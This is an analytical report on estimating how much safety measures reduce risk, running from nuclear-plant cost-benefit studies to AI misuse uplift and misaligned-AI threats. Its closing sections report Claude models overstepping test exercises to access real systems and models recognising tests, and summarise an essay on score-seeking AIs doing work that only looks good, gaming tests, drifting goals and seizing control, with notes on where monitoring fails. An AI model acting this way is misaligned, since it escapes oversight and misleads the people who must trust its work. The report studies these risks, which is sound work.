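These estimates depend heavily on the version of the model. In 1992, it predicted core damage from faults inside the plant, not counting fires, about once in 4,700 years, and by 2006 about once in 251,000 years. The plant had become safer because it had installed new steam generators and a power link between its reactors, but better data and more detailed modeling also lowered the estimate. The analysts didn't work out how much each change contributed, so it is hard to say how much safer the reactor had become.

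They then convert the harm to money using the NRC's formula:

net value = averted radiation exposure of the public + averted property damage outside the plant + averted radiation exposure of workers + averted costs at the plant − cost of the measure

They count $2,000 of harm for each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. The NRC has since updated that figure. They also discount future harm by 7% a year, so preventing one dollar of expected harm in each of the 20 years of a renewed license is worth $10.76 instead of $20.

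The next step is to calculate the maximum benefit, which is the value of eliminating every severe accident in the model. For Unit 1 it is $5,120,856 over the 20 years, although the itemized figures in the same analysis add up to about $9,000 more. Roughly two-thirds of the benefit comes from avoiding property damage outside the plant, and a quarter comes from avoiding radiation exposure of the public.

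Preventing disasters that could cost tens of billions of dollars is worth only $5 million because these accidents are so rare in the model. Before discounting, the maximum benefit corresponds to about $476,000 a year, or roughly $24 billion once in 51,000 years.

The maximum benefit lets analysts reject expensive measures quickly. A measure that costs more than $5.1 million cannot be worth buying for Unit 1, however well it works. This would not help the invented AI company, because its maximum benefit, from eliminating all 15,500 expected deaths, would be $220 billion a year.

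Beaver Valley's analysts collected 189 candidate measures from their risk model, earlier safety reviews, the industry's standard list and the plant's own staff. According to the NRC's review of the analysis, *NUREG-1437, Supplement 36* (2009), they dropped 126 that either didn't suit the reactor's design, were already in place, duplicated other candidates or cost more than the maximum benefit.

For the remaining 63 measures, the analysts changed the model to represent the reactor with the measure in place and ran it again. A measure's benefit is the resulting fall in the total cost of accidents. The analysts needed only 39 runs because several measures often targeted the same failure.

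The analysts usually began by assuming that a measure would completely eliminate the failure it targeted. This exaggerates the benefit but saves work, because a measure that costs too much even on this assumption needs no further study. One example was a system to protect against large pipe breaks, the accident that once dominated reactor regulation. Eliminating every loss of coolant from a broken pipe would be worth only $10,700, and the analysts assumed any new hardware would cost at least $100,000.

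### One measure accepted and one rejected

Unit 1's emergency batteries are in rooms with concrete block walls, which could fail in an earthquake and damage the batteries. The plant could install restraints to hold up the walls. When the analysts ran the model without these wall failures, core damage became 15.46% less frequent and the expected radiation dose outside the plant fell by 26.43%. The benefit was $1,302,000 and the cost was $300,000, so the net benefit was about $1 million. The analysts accepted the measure as potentially worth its cost.

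A review in the 1990s found the walls satisfactory and recommended no further action, partly because they contributed little to the total frequency of core damage. By 2006, the model's estimate of that total had fallen to about a seventh of its 1995 level. The walls probably mattered more because the other risks had shrunk.

The analysts rejected a new system to protect the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant. The seals need cooling, and without it they can leak enough coolant to expose the core. Eliminating these leaks would reduce the frequency of core damage by 28.87% and the expected dose outside the plant by 24.74%. The benefit was $1,303,000, almost exactly the same as for the walls, but the system would cost more than $4 million, exceeding the benefit by at least $2.7 million.

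The NRC asked whether the company could protect the seals more cheaply, perhaps with a self-contained diesel pump or a connection to the other reactor. The company replied that these options would still cost too much to change the decision.

| Measure at Unit 1 | Fall in frequency of core damage | Fall in expected dose outside the plant | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
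| Restraints for battery-room walls | 15.46% | 26.43% | $1,302,000 | $300,000 | $4.34 |
| Backup supply for an emergency water tank | 17.01% | 13.77% | $729,000 | $200,000 | $3.65 |
| Stronger racks for a backup generator's batteries | 14.95% | 9.82% | $525,000 | $300,000 | $1.75 |
| Fire barriers between ventilation fans | 1.55% | 2.69% | $133,000 | $80,000 | $1.66 |
| New cooling system for pump seals | 28.87% | 24.74% | $1,303,000 | Over $4,000,000 | Under $0.33 |

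A company that cared only about preventing core damage would rank the pump seals first and the walls third. The walls do better when the analysts also count what happens after core damage, because the accidents the walls prevent tend to release more radiation. They do better still when the analysts account for cost.

The analysts also checked whether different assumptions would change their decisions. The benefit of the pump-seal system rose to $1,867,000 with a discount rate of 3%, and to $2,535,000 with core damage about twice as frequent, the upper end of their uncertainty range. Both figures were still well below $4 million. The analysts also considered a device for closing a stuck safety valve, along with new instructions for operators, which would cost $50,000 and had a benefit of only about $31,500. They kept this measure because its benefit rose to $62,900 at the upper end of the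 range.

Analysts can't safely copy results from one reactor to another, even at the same site. At Unit 1, preventing all failures of the battery power system would be worth $13,900. At Unit 2, it would be worth about $1.5 million, and a portable generator that might prevent them would cost $120,000. Unit 2 lacks Unit 1's extra pump, which can keep cooling the reactor after the batteries run out.

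Generous assumptions can also hide harm that a measure would cause. The analysts considered connecting the two reactors' containment buildings, which could relieve the pressure in one after an accident. Using the connection would contaminate both reactors, but the calculated benefit leaves out the cost of cleaning up the undamaged one. A complete calculation would give the connection a negative fraction for that harm, because the connection would increase it. The omission didn't affect the decision, because the connection would cost more than $10 million.

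This procedure works better for deciding whether a measure is worth considering than for ranking the measures that pass. Analysts refine a generous estimate only until they can tell whether the benefit exceeds the cost, so some benefits in the table are more exaggerated than others. Small differences between the ratios therefore mean little. The large difference between the walls and the pump seals is more reliable, because the benefit estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse it.

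A company doesn't have to adopt a measure that passes the test. License renewal is mainly about managing aging equipment, and none of the five measures that passed at Unit 1 had to do with aging. The company added them to its long-range planning, and it already intended to buy a portable pump by the end of 2007 to refill the water tank.

All five measures cost $300,000 or less. This is typical, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which found that the measures worth buying are mostly new procedures and minor changes to equipment. The maximum benefit is small because reactors already have many expensive safety systems, which in the model have already removed much of the risk. The low costs therefore don't show that large safety projects are generally a waste of money.

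### Finding the parts that matter most

Running a large model again for every idea takes time, so engineers first look for the components that contribute most to the risk. They use statistics called importance measures, two of which carry the same information:

risk reduction worth = current risk ÷ risk if the component never failed

Fussell-Vesely importance = (current risk − risk if the component never failed) ÷ current risk

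Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from accidents in which the component fails. If it is 20%, a perfect component would leave 80% of the risk, and risk reduction worth would be 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. In general:

risk reduction worth = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance)

Some of Beaver Valley's older tables give risk reduction worth as its reciprocal, a number below one, so readers have to check which form a table uses.

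At Unit 1, the component with the highest risk reduction worth was a valve in the system that draws cooling water from the river. Its score was 1.15, so a valve that never failed would reduce the frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant by about 13%. Halving the valve's chance of failing would reduce that frequency by about 6.5%.

Engineers can use such scores to avoid studying measures that could never pay for themselves. Beaver Valley's analysts looked at components with a risk reduction worth above 1.005, which corresponds to about 0.5% of the frequency of core damage. The NRC calculated that eliminating a risk of that size would be worth about $25,000, which might pay for a new procedure but not for new hardware.

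Murray and colleagues suggest using models of AI risk in a similar way, to find bottlenecks on the routes to harm. In the earlier example, ten criminal groups attack company networks and cause $44 million in expected damage a year. If they could no longer trick employees, they would still get in through software flaws and cause $20 million in damage, so tricking employees has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 55%. If they could no longer install malicious code, they would cause no damage, so that step has an importance of 100%. The two scores add up to more than 100% because one attack can involve both steps, and stopping both would save no more than $44 million.

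A third statistic measures how much worse things would get if a component stopped working:

risk achievement worth = risk if the component always failed ÷ current risk

Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding what to maintain than what to improve. For example, a component might fail only once in 100,000 times it is needed, but make core damage 1,000 times as frequent if it never worked. Its Fussell-Vesely importance would be only about 1%, so improving it would achieve very little, but neglecting it could be disastrous.

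For the same reason, a low Fussell-Vesely score is a poor argument for removing a working safety system. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019) describes a new system that would halve a plant's risk if it never failed. If it fails once in 200 times, its Fussell-Vesely importance after installation is only about 0.5%, because the score includes only the accidents that happen when the system fails and leaves out the much larger number it prevents.

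None of these statistics includes cost. They can also miss a large part of the harm, because engineers often calculate them for the frequency of core damage. Preventing every steam generator tube rupture in Unit 1 would have almost no effect on that frequency, but it would reduce the expected dose outside the plant by 0.46%, because radioactive material can escape through a broken tube without passing through the containment building. A filtered vent would have no effect on the frequency but could reduce the expected dose by 26.57%. Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating importance from expected harm instead.

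Importance scores also can't identify a danger that the model leaves out. Beaver Valley's model excludes high winds, floods from outside the plant, and accidents at nearby facilities or on transport routes, because an earlier review estimated that each would cause core damage less than once in a million years. In the 1995 model, the total rate of core damage was about 144 per million years, so a hazard just under that limit would have added less than 1%. By 2006 the total was about 19.5 per million years, and the same hazard would have added about 5%, which is ten times the share at which the analysts began to pay attention to a single component.

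## Estimating the effect on deliberate misuse

Reactor analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for people who might use AI to start an epidemic or hack a power company. Such people can also hide or change their plans. To value a safeguard against misuse, an analyst has to estimate how many people would attempt it, how much AI would help them, and how much of that help the safeguard would remove.

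Uplift is the help a model gives attackers beyond what they could have found elsewhere. If 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15% can with the internet and an AI model, the uplift is five percentage points. An AI company that makes its model refuse every dangerous question can lower the success rate to 10%, but no further.

### Who could attack and who would

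*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes these estimates for one kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other defenses, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

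Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. Each pair of figures in the table lists the baseline first and the future with AI second.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
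| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Number who would try each year, per million who could | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.132 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

The last row is the product of the other three, so it leaves out the effect of police and other defenses. Total attempts rise from 0.017 a year, or about one every 59 years, to 0.19 a year, or about one every five. After allowing for defenses and a roughly 20% chance that an attack starts an epidemic, Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% in the baseline and about 1% with AI.

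Most of the increase comes from people with science degrees. Righetti assumes that AI would enable eleven times as many of them to make the virus, and that those who could would also be twice as likely to try. Researchers can test the first assumption in a laboratory, but it is hard to see how anyone could test the second. If AI made people more capable but no more willing, total attempts would be about 0.10 a year instead of 0.19.

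The value of a safeguard depends on the assumptions about both capability and willingness. Suppose a filter on AI models kept the share of science graduates capable of an attempt at 6% instead of 11%. It would prevent 0.06 attempts a year, almost a third of the total. If AI didn't make people more willing to try, the same filter would prevent only 0.03 attempts a year.

Righetti's median estimate rises from 2,000 deaths a year in the baseline (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Ranking safety measures by expected harm requires averages, however, and a small chance of an enormous death toll raises the average much more than the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal, with a long tail of high values, each average is about four times its median, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. An analyst who compared the median for epidemics with the average for a better-understood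 danger would therefore undervalue safeguards against epidemics.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the analysis and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's model before making their estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than the same answer from people who hadn't.

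### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Those figures assume no new safeguards. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), also covers safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

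The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute asked the participants to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% with two safeguards in place. One was a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The other combined protection against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions) with a rule that the weights of the most advanced models stay private. The two safeguards also brought the estimated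 risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had helped 10% of non-experts.

An analyst could enter this fall in an effect table as a fraction of the risk that AI added or of the total risk. The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, which is 89% of the added risk but only 68% of the total. The 89% figure suits jailbreak protection, which can only affect attackers who use AI. The 68% figure is better for DNA screening, which could also stop attackers who don't.

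Reducing the chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. The Transportation Department values each death prevented at $14.2 million, so preventing 850 is worth about $12 billion. If a typical epidemic killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's middle estimate, the safeguards would prevent 21,250 expected deaths a year. The survey question set only a minimum death toll, so the same forecasts fit both estimates, which differ by a factor of 25.

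The combined figure also isn't enough to choose between the safeguards, because one of them might account for nearly all of the reduction. If they were equally effective and worked independently, each would cut the risk by 43%, so the first one a government adopted would lower it from 1.25% to 0.71% and the second would lower it to 0.4%. To estimate each safeguard's effect, an analyst needs four forecasts from each expert: one with neither safeguard, one with each alone and one with both.

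An expert's forecast does not quite isolate the effect of a safety measure. Someone asked to imagine strict DNA-screening laws in the major economies may also picture governments that take biosecurity seriously in other ways, and lower their forecast of the risk partly for that reason. The estimated effect of screening would then include the effects of those other policies.

The participants were also wrong about how soon AI would reach one of the capabilities. Most expected it to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. In joint testing with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

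### A laboratory trial of uplift

The virology test measures what AI models know, but an attacker has to do physical lab work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a randomized trial of that work. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, along with their surveys of 77 forecasters before and after the forecasters learned the results.

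Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. Their three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

Almost no one completed all three tasks. The success rate was 6.6% in the internet group and 5.2% in the group that also had AI, or roughly five people and four people out of about 76 in each. A trial this small can rule out a very large uplift, but by a rough calculation the result is still compatible with AI doubling the success rate.

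The forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but their results are some reason not to rely only on subject experts when estimating uplift.

Of the 65 people who answered the second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same, and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest given how far off their forecasts of the trial had been, but the trial covered only one group of possible attackers and only mid-2025 models.

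Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result in a repeat of the trial would change the forecasts. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

These answers fit a simple pattern. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% have nothing to do with novices, and that the other 0.1 rises in proportion to novices' success:

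risk with five times the success = 0.2% + (5 × 0.1%) = 0.7%

risk with ten times the success = 0.2% + (10 × 0.1%) = 1.2%

The first result equals the median forecast and the second is close to it. The fixed part makes sense, because the survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and trained scientists don't need the help that AI gives novices. It also limits how much a safeguard can reduce the risk. If AI had raised novices' success rate to 25% and a safeguard halved that rate, the risk would fall from 0.7% to 0.45%, a reduction of 36% rather than 50%.

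After learning the results, the forecasters expected novices with AI to have a 7% success rate in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could easily be too low, because participants in the earlier survey badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, applies the six-step method of Murray and colleagues to nine types of attack. For each type, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, both with and without AI.

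In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attributes the increase to all four quantities, in proportions that vary between types of attack. AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse. A safeguard designed only to keep amateurs from succeeding would therefore fail to prevent much of the additional harm.

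The estimates of the four quantities aren't equally reliable. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one of the models, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas an estimate of the number of new attackers has no fixed upper limit.

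The researchers used language models in place of human experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. When compared directly, the language models' probability estimates were close to the human ones. But their estimates of the increases in attackers, attempts and damage were often much smaller, and their estimates of total risk were lower. The risk models that rely on these estimates may therefore understate the benefit of safeguards that discourage attackers or limit how often they can attack.

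The researchers also estimated that the risk would again be significantly higher if AI could reliably do every task in their two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. AI has come close to that on Cybench, where the top score was about 93% by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. But on BountyBench, the best models solved no more than 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt.

The researchers say that people shouldn't yet base decisions on their exact numbers, and offer the comparisons between and within models as a proof of concept. In one such comparison, of the 14 stages of attack in a standard industry catalog, AI seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Defenders could reasonably look for measures at those stages, though the amount of uplift varied considerably within each one.

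### How much harm limited access would prevent

Anterola and colleagues extend the calculation to a choice that every AI developer faces, which is whom to let use a model. They estimate the additional harm from a model that anyone can use through an online service, then multiply it by a number for each other way of releasing it:

additional harm under a release condition = additional harm with public access × exposure multiplier

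Public access has a multiplier of 1. Restricting the service to vetted customers brings it below 1, and publishing the weights can push it above 1 because people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The multiplier also shows how much harm a safeguard prevents. If vetting customers has a multiplier of 0.2, it removes 80% of the additional harm.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence of what AI adds from a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

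They compare the resulting harm with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California uses in its legal definition of a catastrophic AI risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion in additional damage a year. The result changes in proportion to the starting estimate, as these figures calculated from theirs show:

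| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Additional yearly damage with public access | Exposure that keeps damage below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, and this is the conclusion Anterola and colleagues are most confident in. Limiting use to the company brings the estimate much closer to the acceptable range. The researchers can't say whether limiting access to trusted customers would be enough, because the answer depends on their assumptions.

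The exposure multipliers are the weakest part. Anterola and colleagues chose them without a source, and say a real estimate would require auditing how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get past monitoring, and how easily attackers can steal accounts or buy access through someone else. A company could measure many of these, but until it does, the calculation can only show how effective a safeguard would need to be.

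The $500 billion estimate is also shaky. It includes what people spend on defense and is 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, though many crimes go unreported. The $1 billion limit is a poor comparison because the law applies it to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total. Their evidence about AI depends on how much computing power the testers allow. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by as much as 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

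Like other thresholds, the $1 billion limit is a poor guide to choosing between measures. Suppose vetting customers cut exposure from 100% to 10%, and a much stricter scheme cut it to 1.5%. In the middle row, basic vetting would prevent $60 billion in damage a year but fail to meet the limit, because about $7 billion would remain. The stricter scheme would meet the limit, but it would prevent less than $6 billion more. A company that could afford only basic vetting should still adopt it.

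### A test score is not expected harm

AI developers have far more test scores than estimates of harm, so they may be tempted to treat a lower score as a proportional cut in risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026, is a good case for examining this. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data.

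Moonshot reported that, in its own hacking test, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run commands the attacker chooses. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

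The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, than by tasks solved, which fell by about a tenth. It also depends on the number of attempts allowed, which was three in this test. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the chance of success on one attempt would have fallen from 54% to 43%, a reduction of about a fifth. After ten attempts, both versions would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap wouldn't close as completely, but the measure would probably hinder an attacker who keeps trying less than the test suggests.

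To get from these scores to expected harm, an analyst would need to estimate several other things:

- how many attackers would use the model, how often they would attack and how much damage each success would do
- what share of their attacks would depend on writing an exploit, since many attackers use stolen passwords or trick employees
- how much a lower score would reduce their success in practice, when they can try again or do part of the work themselves
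- what they would use instead (DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count)
- how cheaply someone could restore the lost skill by training the published model on hacking material
- how much the removal would hurt defenders who use the model to find flaws in their own software

Suppose the version with full hacking skills would cause $10 billion in additional damage a year, and 30% of that damage depends on writing exploits. If the removal prevents 10.5% of those attacks, matching the fall in tasks solved, it saves $315 million a year. If half of the attackers behind the prevented attacks instead switch to another model and do just as well, the saving drops to $158 million, or 1.6% of the $10 billion. It falls further if anyone retrains the model and shares the result.

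These numbers are invented. The true effect could also be larger than the scores suggest, because the tasks that only the unrestricted version could solve may be the hardest, and the hardest exploits may be the ones that get attackers into the most valuable targets. The test result alone isn't enough to tell whether the scores overstate or understate the effect.

Moonshot's argument for the measure is that it didn't want an open model to extend what the most capable hacking systems can do. The company says that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than closed models released three or more months earlier, and that defenders benefit from open access too. If attackers can already use something better, the release may add little harm even though the score is high. But closed models come with monitoring and account bans, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

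Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three new simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic released in June. This supports Moonshot's claim about the delay. It also means a model that scored 81% on Moonshot's test is among the most capable hacking tools that anyone can download. But outside testers can't measure how much removing the data achieved, because Moonshot published only the version with the data removed.

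Removing data may still be worthwhile, partly because developers have few other ways to make an open model safer. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in government tests, the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Even a 1.6% saving would be worth $158 million a year in the invented example, and filtering training data could cost much less than that.

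### Why misuse is hard to estimate

Past events offer little guidance about the worst kinds of misuse. If the chance of a catastrophic human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year, the chance of going 50 years without one would be 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore favor the lower rate by less than two to one, even though a safeguard would be five times as valuable at the higher rate. Minor attacks are more common, but analysts can't simply extrapolate from them to catastrophic ones, because the people who commit minor attacks may have different aims and skills.

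Intentions are even harder to estimate, because people who plan attacks hide their plans, and those who give up because of a safeguard usually leave no trace. An AI company can count the dangerous requests it blocks, but most of them may come from students, researchers and curious people, so blocking a thousand requests might prevent one attack or none.

If Righetti overestimated willingness by the same factor for every group, DNA screening and filters on AI models would still rank in the same order. The error would matter when a company compared either of them with a safeguard against cyberattacks, or decided how much to spend in total. The ranking could change if the error varied between groups, since screening might stop trained biologists while a filter mostly hinders novices. Attackers may also switch methods, so a safeguard may only move the harm elsewhere.

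The wording of a scenario can change an estimate as much as the evidence does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert raised their estimate of the risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% when asked to assume that AI would match the best team of virologists. AI had already done so. Yet when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey later in 2025, the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The surveys had different respondents, so the comparison isn't exact. But people may give more weight to a capability they are asked to imagine than to one that already exists and hasn't led to a disaster.

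A single median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Before they saw the trial's results, a quarter of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth at least 200 times as much to the second group as to the first. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers. Some of that agreement may come from better evidence and some from people moving toward the group. An analyst can't easily separate the two without an epidemic to check the forecasts against.

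## Estimating the effect on misaligned AI

The invented AI company choosing among four measures assumed that monitoring its AI agents would remove 25% of the expected harm from misaligned AI. A real company can't look that figure up. Analysts of misuse can at least count criminals and past attacks, but nobody has seen a misaligned AI cause a catastrophe, so analysts have to infer a measure's effect from much smaller failures, most of which happen in tests.

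### Failure rates and the chance of catastrophe

Some of those failures have affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

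Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four.

These searches give very different failure rates. The model overstepped in 21% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found one incident per 47,000 transcripts in its first scan and one per 120 million in its wider search. Much of the difference is because the model had more opportunity to overstep in AISI's runs. AISI had given it a hacking task and an internet connection, whereas only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wider search showed enough sign of internet access to get a second look. An analyst who wants a single failure rate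 has to decide which of these situations most resembles the dangerous one.

These rates help estimate the number of failures in the three-term formula for expected harm, but not the chance that a failure leads to disaster. A record without catastrophes doesn't settle how likely one is either. Suppose all 481 million transcripts had given a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Since none occurred, we could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 1 in 160 million per transcript (three divided by the number of trials). A company whose models did a billion similar tasks a year could still expect as many as six catastrophes in that time.

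Tests can also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In the four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model may do things in what it believes is a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere, or it may behave unusually well because it expects to be graded. A measure that only teaches a model to recognize tests lowers the failure rate without reducing the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

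The failures that developers can measure today may not be the ones that would lead to a catastrophe. Connecting the two requires an account of how a misaligned AI could cause one.

### Four routes from chasing scores to losing control

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen, starts from developers' experience that AI models often try to score well instead of doing what people want. For example, models write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or play down flaws in their work. Mallen calls AIs with such aims fitness-seekers. One fitness-seeker might pursue a high score on its current task, and another might try to remain the model that the company uses.

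Mallen considers fitness-seekers less dangerous than schemers, which fake good behavior in pursuit of a long-term goal that requires taking power from people. Satisfying a fitness-seeker usually takes few resources, its copies have little reason to help one another, and it tends to misbehave visibly at first. But Mallen describes four ways fitness-seekers could cause people to lose control.

An AI might do work that only looks good, which Mallen calls "Potemkin work". A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check, and safety research is hard to check. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check, because developers can run the new model and see whether it performs better. Developers who hand both kinds of research to AI could therefore speed up progress in AI capabilities while relying on safety work that is worse than it looks. Mallen thinks Potemkin work is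 plausibly the main danger from fitness-seekers.

An AI's goals might also drift while people are using it. One copy might pick up an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the goal on to other copies through shared notes or code. This would only have to happen once. Mallen's example of a trait spreading this way is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

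Because satisfying a fitness-seeker takes few resources, outsiders can manipulate it. A hostile person or another AI could promise it high scores in return for working against its developers.

A very capable AI might also seize control to secure the outcome it seeks, even one as modest as a high score. People are unpredictable, so if the AI could easily overpower them, force might be more reliable than their cooperation.

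The table sorts Mallen's arguments about particular measures by route. No entry is based on measurement, and a dash means Mallen makes no specific argument.

| Measure | Work that only looks good | Drifting goals | Manipulation by others | Seizing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better grading of hard-to-check work | Helps | — | — | — |
| Rewards for long-term results | May help | — | May make it worse | — |
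| Giving the AI the cheap reward it seeks while it appears to cooperate | May help, but may make the AI less useful | May help, but may strengthen ambitious goals | Helps | Helps for a time |
| Monitoring and restrictions that assume a hostile AI | No help | May help | Unreliable when the danger is greatest | Unreliable when the danger is greatest |
| Limits on communication between copies | — | Helps | — | — |
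| Training the AI to respond only to its developers' incentives | — | — | Helps | — |
| Continued training on real work | May only hide it | May help | — | May make it worse |
| Preventing fitness-seeking in the first place | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A single effectiveness score for any of these measures would hide which problems it reduces and which it leaves alone or makes worse. Monitoring can stop a dangerous action, but it doesn't improve mediocre safety research. Rewarding an AI for long-term results might improve its research, but might also make it easier for outsiders to sway with distant rewards. Continued training on real work could keep a model's goals steadier, but the model might come to treat the company's whole operation as one task, which would give its copies a reason to work together against their developers.

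Preventing fitness-seeking would help on all four routes, but Mallen warns that some ways of preventing it might produce schemers instead. That harm would need its own column, because the four routes don't include AIs that scheme from the start.

Some entries could even change sign depending on the plan for safety. Better safety research by AI is clearly good if people plan to rely on that research. But Mallen notes that if safety depends on slowing AI development while people do the safety work, sloppy AI research could help by giving them more time.

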